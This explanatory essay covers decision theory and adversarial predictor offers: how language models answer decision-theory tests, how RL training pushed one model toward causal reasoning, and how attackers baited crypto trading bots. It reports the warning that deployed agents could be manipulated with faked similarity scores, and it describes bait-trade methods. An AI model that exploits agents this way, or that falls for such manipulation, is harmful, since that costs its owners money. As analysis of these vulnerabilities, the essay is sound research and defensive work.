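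On this test, agreeing with EDT mostly means disagreeing with CDT, because EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer to most questions. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

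The difference matters because a predictor can exploit EDT too. In one of the 12 cases, a perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million. She sends it only if either a scandal is going to cost the agent $150 million or the agent will pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying would be proof that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays, even though the payment doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and it never loses the $100 million.

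Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it recognized the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and wrote the answer it thought the question expected. Its refusal may therefore reflect its knowledge of the literature, and it might respond differently to an unfamiliar demand.

Some of the attitude questions measure more than whether a model favors EDT or CDT. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, found that 16 of Claude Opus 4.7's departures from EDT came from such questions. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, though someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same. The test therefore probably understates how often the model favors EDT.

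A less formal test shows that one answer can reveal little about how a model reasons. In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, all seven models tested on Newcomb's problem in early 2026 took one box. The writer then asked what they would do if the opaque box's prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With that prize, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above 1/2 + 1,000/(2 × 1,001), or about 0.9995. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4 both calculated that one box was worth about $990 and two boxes about $1,010. DeepSeek switched to two boxes, but Grok still took one, which neither EDT nor CDT recommends at those values. A model that takes one box out of habit might not apply the reasoning behind one-boxing to a sale it hasn't seen before.

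Even a model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem for good reasons may be a causal reasoner that suspects it is the predictor's simulation, a possibility Cooper and colleagues study. Such a model would still buy from a seller who predicts its choices from sales records rather than by simulating it.

### What models do in games

The answers so far are statements about hypothetical cases, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of their own behavior were almost unrelated to how they behaved. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models make choices in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

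Before choosing, each model received a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar the other player was to it. A causal reasoner ignores the score, because its choice can't change the other player's. An evidential reasoner cooperates if the score is high enough. In Kundu and colleagues' formal model of the game, cooperation is the only stable choice when the score is above 50 percent.

When given no score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given one, six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. In their written reasoning, these models appealed to their own gain and rarely to the other player's, so they seem to have cooperated because of evidential reasoning rather than generosity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was erratic, cooperating 70 percent of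 the time at a score of 80 percent and not at all at higher scores. Each cooperation rate comes from only ten choices.

GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100 percent. Its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence. A causal reasoner thinks the same way about the seller's boxes, so this model seems the most likely of the nine to buy.

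The models that responded to the score often did so regardless of what it measured. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high, even though the prompt explained that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, at a score of 100 percent. Evidential reasoning protects an agent from the box seller, but it also lets anyone who can fake the evidence exploit the agent. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with made-up scores, for example by claiming to be nearly identical to a model and then defecting when it cooperates.

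None of these studies reports how a model responds to the adversarial offer itself. A test could give a model a budget, tell it the seller's accuracy, and let it choose whether to buy a box. It would also need a second version in which a coin decides which box is empty. Every model should buy in that version, because a $1 box holds $1.50 on average. A model that buys there but declines when the seller's accuracy is 0.75 is using that accuracy to value the box. A model that buys in both versions is either reasoning causally or ignoring the terms, and its written reasoning might show which.

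### When the environment predicts the learner

An agent can learn that an offer is bad without having a decision theory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. A value-based learner keeps an estimate of each action's reward. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another as an experiment.

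Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied value-based learners whose rewards can depend on both the action they take and their policy, which is the set of probabilities with which they choose each action. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given how the environment responds to that policy.

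In Newcomb's problem, this rules out taking one box if the predictor knows only the learner's probabilities. Suppose the learner takes one box 99 percent of the time, so the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.99. The box is equally likely to be full whichever action the learner takes, so taking one box earns an average of $990,000 and taking both earns $991,000. The learner therefore estimates a higher value for taking both and does so more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. Taking both still earns $1,000 more on average however often the box is filled, so the learner ends up taking both and finding the opaque box empty.

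The result reverses if the predictor foresees each choice, including exploratory ones, with 99 percent accuracy. The learner's average results then match what an evidential reasoner would expect, so it learns to take one box without philosophical reasoning. Simple learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) similarly learned the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

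Other kinds of learner can do better against predictors that respond to a policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that considers several models of its environment and picks the policy whose worst-case expected reward is highest. The agent found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but it is a proof of concept for very simple problems, and nobody trains commercial language models this way.

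### Training that favors causal reasoning

Companies use reinforcement learning to train language models. Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen that this may push the models toward causal decision theory (CDT), because many training methods favor actions that *cause* high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment on this, in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Both copies earned 1 point if they both cooperated and nothing if they both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point and the other gained 2.

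For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above average. Suppose eight cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07 points. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. The copies of the model share the same probabilities but draw their answers separately, so a copy that happens to defect does better than those that cooperate. Training therefore favors defection, even though the group would earn more if everyone cooperated. The same thing happens to the learner in Newcomb's problem.

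Training changed Kimi's stated views as well as its play. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked directly. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and only two switched the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, Kimi said yes in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 after.

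The researchers chose their setup to produce the effect with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on games like this one. In more ordinary training with several agents, the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker, and other training could undo its effect. For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each model chose FDT 100 times out of 100. The experiment still shows that a later version of a model could favor a different theory without anyone intending it.

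### The repeated box sale

Suppose a value-based learner repeatedly faces the seller of boxes, who predicts each purchase with an accuracy of 0.75. The learner earns an average of −$0.25 from box 1, −$0.25 from box 2 and $0 from declining. Once its estimates reflect these averages, it stops buying except when it experiments, and it doesn't need to model why the boxes are so often empty.

A learner that has stopped buying can start again if the seller can't foresee its experiments. Suppose she knows which option it currently favors, and when it favors declining, she leaves one box, chosen at random, empty. Its experimental purchases then gain 50 cents on average, which raises its estimates of what buying is worth until it favors buying. Declining isn't ratifiable against this seller, so by Bell and colleagues' theorem the learner can't settle on it. Buying each box half the time would be ratifiable,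 but a learner that nearly always takes the option with the highest estimate can't keep to an even split. Bell and colleagues also proved that in some problems a learner normally can't reach the ratifiable policy, and so never settles.

The learner's losses are still limited. Suppose that after each purchase it moves its estimate for the box it bought a tenth of the way toward the result. If the estimate is −$0.05 and the learner finds a prize in an experimental purchase, gaining $2, the estimate rises to about $0.16. The learner now favors that box, so the seller leaves it empty. After one loss the estimate is $0.04, and after a second it is −$0.06, so the learner stops, having lost the $2 it gained.

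More generally, each purchase changes the estimate by a tenth of the difference between the result and the old estimate. Adding up all purchases of one box gives

sum of results = sum of the estimates before each purchase + 10 × (final estimate − starting estimate).

Except when experimenting, the learner buys a box only when its estimate for that box is at least zero, and no estimate can fall below −$1. If the estimate starts at zero, the learner can therefore lose at most $10 on that box, plus $1 for each experiment, however well the seller predicts. It does worse than a buyer who chooses by a private coin flip and gains an average of 50 cents a sale, but an orthodox causal reasoner loses money for as long as the offers continue.

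Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, make this kind of learning a standard of rationality for agents that can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Roughly, a rational agent in their theory tests infinitely often every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and it follows those that yield the high rewards they predict. In the box sale, the orthodox causal argument amounts to a hypothesis that predicts a gain of at least 50 cents from some box. If purchases based on this hypothesis lose an average of 25 cents, the prediction fails and the agent stops following the hypothesis.

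An agent can test a hypothesis infinitely often and still lose little per offer if the tests become rarer. If it tested the causal argument on offers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would run 100 tests in 10,000 offers. At 25 cents a test, it would lose about $25, or a quarter of a cent per offer.

### When experience doesn't protect

Learning takes time, and a seller can limit how much the buyer learns. A $1 purchase with a $3 prize has a standard deviation of about $1.30, so a buyer needs about 108 purchases before an average loss of 25 cents is twice the standard error. By then he has lost about $27. Against a seller with an accuracy of 0.55 and $2.10 prizes, he loses an average of 5.5 cents a sale but needs about 1,440 purchases, and loses about $79. A cautious learner can therefore lose more in total to a weaker predictor, because his smaller average loss takes longer to detect.

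The seller could sell one box for $10,000 and never return, so the buyer would have no repeated offers to learn from. A buyer who reasons causally could then learn only from other deals, and only if he recognized them as relevant.

Copies of an agent have the same problem if they don't share their experience. If 10,000 copies each accept one offer, they lose $2,500 in total on average, but each copy sees only its own result, which is a win a quarter of the time. A shared record of purchases could reveal the pattern after about 108 sales. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while customers use it, so a copy can take earlier losses into account only if someone adds them to its memory or instructions. The company that trains the model could also use the results in later training, but it would first have to collect them from many customers.

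The seller can also change the form of the offer. The sale of two boxes, the sale of ten boxes, the round of rock-paper-scissors and the fee for canceling Tuesday's sale all exploit the same reasoning. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each offer would have to lose money on each one to learn to refuse it. If it used a single estimate for all deals with strangers, it would learn faster but might turn down honest deals.

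Changing the stakes also defeats the limit on the learner's losses, which assumes that no purchase can lose more than $1. A seller could fill both boxes for ten $1 sales, losing $20 in total, and then offer an empty box for $100. Having seen only gains, the learner would buy it, and the seller would end up $80 ahead.

The way a learner is scored can also remove its protection. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize a score that an overseer bases on expected value. Depending on the situation, the agent's behavior follows either its own decision theory or the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. Suppose an owner trains a purchasing agent. If he waits until it has opened the box and scores it by the money it made, it can learn to decline. If he scores each purchase in advance by orthodox CDT, at least one box always scores 50 cents or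 more, so the agent learns to keep buying no matter how many boxes turn out to be empty.

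## Are such offers a practical risk now?

An agent that would keep buying empty boxes loses money only if someone offers them. To exploit today's AI agents this way, a seller would need to find agents with the authority to spend money, and she would have to make her prediction before they chose. She would also have to convince them that she had filled the boxes as described and that she predicts as well as she claims. The agents' owners must not have told them to refuse odd deals, and the money at stake must be enough to cover what she spends on prediction.

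### What the seller would need

Any agent that holds a card number or a digital wallet can spend up to whatever limit its owner sets, which is also the most a seller can take from it.

The seller could prove that she fixed her prediction in advance by using a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly and that can run programs with fixed rules. She combines the number of the box she wants to leave empty with a long random number, publishes a scrambled version of the two, and deposits $3 with a program on the ledger. Nobody can unscramble the published version, but anyone can check it once she reveals the two numbers. The buyer pays $1 and names a box, and then she reveals the numbers. If they match the scrambled version and the box is the one the buyer named, she gets her deposit back. Otherwise, including if she reveals nothing, the program pays him the $3. She can leave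 at most one box empty this way, and the ledger shows that she chose it before the buyer named his.

Accuracy is harder to prove. The ledger would show how often past buyers had found an empty box, but the seller could have bought some of those boxes herself. A record of high accuracy drives away evidential reasoners and doesn't attract more causal ones, so she has a reason to make herself look less accurate than she is. If her true accuracy is 0.75 and she adds one fake sale with a winning buyer for each real one, the ledger shows an accuracy of 0.375. An evidential reasoner who trusts that figure expects to gain 0.625 × $3 − $1 = $0.875 from a $1 box, so he buys one, and loses 25 cents on average. Each fake sale costs her only the ledger's fee, because she pays the prize to herself. In an anonymous market, most of her victims would not know how accurate she was.

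An owner's instructions would stop many attempts. A shopping agent told to find running shoes for under $120 has no reason to buy a chance of winning $3. But the seller could disguise the bet as a promotion. Suppose she sells two identical phone cases for $20 each, packs a $3 voucher with one of them, and says that she chose which one by predicting the customer. Other shops sell the same case for $19, so the customer pays $1 extra for a chance of winning $3, as in the adversarial offer. An orthodox causal reasoner told to get the best value would buy one of her cases instead of the $19 one.

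If the stakes are low, a seller who makes such offers may not cover the cost of her forecasts, especially if few of the agents she approaches buy. High stakes attract attention, because an owner is more likely to want to approve a $1,000 purchase himself than a $1 one.

An agent that shops for a customer will therefore often not meet at least one of these requirements. Programs that trade on blockchains come closer to meeting them all, because they have large sums to spend, take almost any deal that looks profitable, and act without asking anyone.

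### Trading programs that others have baited

On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, trades can wait in a public queue before they take effect, and trading programs watch the queue. In a "sandwich", a program buys just before someone else's order, lets that order go through at a worse price, and then immediately sells. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* describes a sandwich in March 2026 in which a person exchanging about $625 for ether, Ethereum's currency, received about 2 percent less than the market rate, a loss of about $13. The program didn't have to predict his trade because his order was already public.

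The programs are also easy to predict. Anyone can copy the current state of the ledger and run a planned trade on the copy to check whether it would look profitable to such a program. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey* describes how attackers baited the programs with trades that looked profitable but triggered hidden code that emptied the programs' accounts. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit someone can make by choosing which transactions enter the ledger and in what order.) Between 2021 and 2025, attackers took at least $2.76 million this way.

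In June 2026, an attacker used a slower trap on JaredFromSubway, a program responsible for an estimated 70 percent of all sandwiches on Ethereum. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, by the security company Blockaid, describes how the attacker created 66 fake currencies and priced them so that trading them looked profitable. The early trades did make money, and one of about $1,000 earned the program about $2. To trade, the program had to give the attacker's code permission to withdraw money from its account, and it left these permissions open afterwards. The attacker let it profit from larger and larger trades until single permissions covered about $160,000, then used all the permissions at once to withdraw about $7.5 million. According to BlockSec, another security company, the operator later put the total loss at about $15 million across several accounts.

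Learning from results would have made things worse for this program, because every trade before the last withdrawal made a profit. The attacker used the same method as a box seller who fills both boxes for several $1 sales and then sells an empty one for $100.

The other large case began in April 2023, when two brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of trading programs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleged that they spent months preparing and learned how their targets traded. Prosecutors said the brothers lured the programs with bait trades and used a software flaw to see and alter transactions that were supposed to be private.

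A jury deadlocked in 2025, and in November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she found prosecutors had failed to prove any material misrepresentation, which a wire fraud conviction requires. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment" with no terms of use. She did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or broken other laws.

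In both episodes, as in the adversarial offer, someone worked out in advance how a program would respond, then built a deal that the program would overvalue and accept. But the box seller has to predict which of two options a buyer will choose, while the people who set these traps only had to predict that a program would take a trade that looked profitable. The box seller also can't change the contents of the boxes after making her prediction, whereas in 2023, according to prosecutors, the brothers changed the trades after the programs had committed to them.

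The most important difference is that the terms were not available to the programs. An evidential reasoner with the same information would have accepted the same trades, so neither episode shows that following CDT costs anyone money. Both episodes do show that people will spend months studying a program's behavior if it controls enough money.

### A curiosity or a live problem?

Someone who thinks taking one box is right could still follow CDT in daily life, because he will almost certainly never meet Newcomb's predictor and so loses next to nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this argument and reply that it doesn't apply to their offer. A seller who earns 25 cents from every causal reasoner she finds has a reason to look for more, whichever decision theory she follows.

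A causal decision theorist could also reply that the theory was never meant for such cases, so testing it on them is like testing how a car performs underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they have little to say against this reply, but they expect most decision theorists to dislike it. Even if the reply were right, they would still want a theory that gives good advice to agents whom others can predict, such as AI systems.

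Casper argues that even a highly intelligent AI system could have an "Achilles heel", which he defines as a lasting flaw in decision-making that design or training can introduce, and that causes failures in unusual situations but little harm in ordinary ones. CDT's weakness against a predictor is one of his candidates. A system could perform very well for years without exposing such a flaw, so good performance is weak evidence that the flaw is absent. Casper also thinks some of these flaws could help people contain a dangerous system.

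The opposing view is that nobody has to accept a bet from a better-informed stranger. Professional traders already avoid them. *Adverse Selection Rules Everything Around Me* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Multicoin Capital, explains that market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, regard trades from better-informed customers as "toxic". They identify these customers by checking whether prices move in the customer's favor after a trade, over periods from a few microseconds to ten minutes. A market maker who tracked the box seller this way would see that she gains 25 cents a sale and would stop dealing with her.

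An orthodox causal reasoner can follow part of this advice. If a stranger offers it a bet on a coin, it can treat the offer as evidence that the coin is biased, because it learns of the offer before it chooses. This protects it against many dishonest dealers, but not against the box offer. Whatever it infers from that offer, it still knows that at most one box is empty, so one of them still looks worth buying. To refuse, it would need a rule from its owner that overrides its own calculation.

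Simpler tricks also pay better. The attacker in June 2026 took $7.5 million from one program after 42 baited transactions. A box seller with an accuracy of 0.75 can earn at most 50 cents per dollar of price, so she would have to sell at least $15 million worth of boxes to make as much. A seller who only wants an AI shopper to choose her product can rewrite the description, as in the marketplace experiments, without offering a bet.

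However, deception has two drawbacks that the adversarial offer avoids. First, it tends to stop working once people notice it. According to Axios' *DOJ busts two brothers for complex $25M Ethereum exploit* (2024), Flashbots, the team behind the software the brothers exploited, released an update to block the method shortly after it was discovered. The adversarial offer doesn't depend on hiding the rules, so an orthodox causal reasoner would still buy after reading a published account of it.

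The other drawback is that deception can be a crime. Clarke acquitted the brothers because she found no misrepresentation. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she also noted they weren't trading on a regulated market with rules against what they did. A box seller who correctly states her terms and accuracy also makes no misrepresentation, though gambling or consumer law might still stop her.

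For now, the skeptics have the better case. The documented losses come from hidden traps, which are more profitable than selling boxes and also work on evidential reasoners. The strongest language models also tend to favor EDT when asked about such problems. The skeptics' case would weaken if owners gave agents large budgets and open-ended instructions to make money, and if those agents reasoned causally about people who could run copies of them. Nothing about the technology prevents that, and the seller's costs would fall as more customers used the same model.

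### What protection costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Does it stop the adversarial offer? | Would it have stopped the June 2026 trap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining deals that depend on a prediction of oneself | Some good deals | Yes, if the agent recognizes the deal | No |
| Private randomness | Almost nothing when the options are equally good | Yes, unless the seller punishes it | No |
| Secret instructions | Less trust from others | Sometimes | No |
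| A different decision rule | Retraining, and new weaknesses | Yes, with a suitable rule | No |
| Approved trading partners and spending caps | Deals with newcomers | Yes | Yes |

A buyer loses nothing by declining the boxes, unless he has a private coin to choose with, which would let him profit from them. Deciding which deals to refuse is harder. Lenders and insurers also set their prices by predicting what customers will do, and an agent that avoided everyone who made predictions about it couldn't buy car insurance. But a lender who correctly predicts that a borrower will repay usually gains along with the borrower. The agent should refuse deals like the box seller's, in which the predictor gains from a correct prediction at the agent's expense.

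A seller need not mention that she is predicting anyone. An agent could guard against this with a cruder rule, such as never paying a stranger for a prize the stranger has hidden. That rule would exclude the boxes and the phone cases, but it would also exclude honest raffles.

Private randomness helps an agent that must choose between two boxes, but it is a poor defense when an attacker only needs the agent to accept an offer. If the trading program JaredFromSubway had skipped half of its trades at random, the attacker would have needed about twice as many baits, and the program would have given up about half of its usual profits.

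*When Frontrunning is Alchemy* reports that 85 percent of trades on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges, which run on the ledger without a central operator, now go through private channels. Those trades account for 95 percent of the money traded. A private channel hides an order from the programs that would sandwich it, but it doesn't hide a trader's habits. JaredFromSubway had traded on a public ledger for years, and the first small bait confirmed how it would respond. Secrecy is also a drawback when someone needs to check an agent before trusting it, as Alice did with Bobble's AI.

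Changing the decision rule is the hardest remedy, and a language model has no simple setting for it. Casper argues that a system will tend toward EDT if it learns only from what actually happened, and toward CDT if it also learns from estimates of what would have happened had it acted differently. An owner who buys access to a finished model doesn't control which way it was trained.

Some changes to the rule also leave the buyer open to exploitation. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that follows whatever plan it would have committed to in advance. In the two-day version of the offer, it refuses to pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's sale, because a plan to buy nothing on either day is better. But the simple sale has only one decision, so this version still buys a box. It is also unclear what this version recommends if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs,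 makes Monday's decision for him.

EDT avoids the boxes but has its own weaknesses. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two decision theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases, and describes a case where EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

Casper retells another such case, which needs no predictor. An agent wakes on Monday in a room that is white or black, depending on a coin toss. It then loses its memory and wakes again on Tuesday. A second coin toss decides whether Tuesday's room is gray or the opposite of Monday's color. Before the experiment, someone offers the agent a bet that wins $22 if Tuesday's room is gray and loses $20 otherwise. The bet is worth $1 on average, so the agent accepts. Each time the agent wakes in a white or black room, it is offered another bet, which wins $9 if Tuesday's room is the opposite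 of Monday's color and loses $24 if it is gray.

Inside a white or black room, the agent thinks "opposite" is twice as likely as "gray", because "opposite" produces two such rooms and "gray" only one. If it follows EDT, it also takes its choice now as evidence that it makes the same choice on the other day, so it values accepting the second bet at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. But accepting leaves it with a total loss of $2 however the coin landed. If the coin said gray, it wins $22 on the first bet and loses $24 on the second. If the coin said opposite, it loses $20 on the first and wins $9 twice on the second. A causal reasoner would count only today's $9, value the second bet at −$2 and refuse it. Memory loss is hard to arrange for a person but easy for a program.

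The last remedy in the table doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. The owner writes ordinary code that blocks any payment that is above a fixed amount or goes to someone who isn't on an approved list. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* traces the June loss to permissions that the program didn't use up or cancel after each trade, so code that canceled them would have left the attacker nothing to withdraw.

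*MEV Is a Trap* recommends rehearsing a trade on a copy of the ledger, which catches traps that are triggered during the trade. A rehearsal wouldn't have helped here, because the rehearsed trades would have made money too. BlockSec therefore advises that trading programs treat unknown code as hostile even when a rehearsal shows a profit. Blockaid, which sells software that enforces approved lists and caps, thinks most trading firms don't apply such limits reliably to every transaction.
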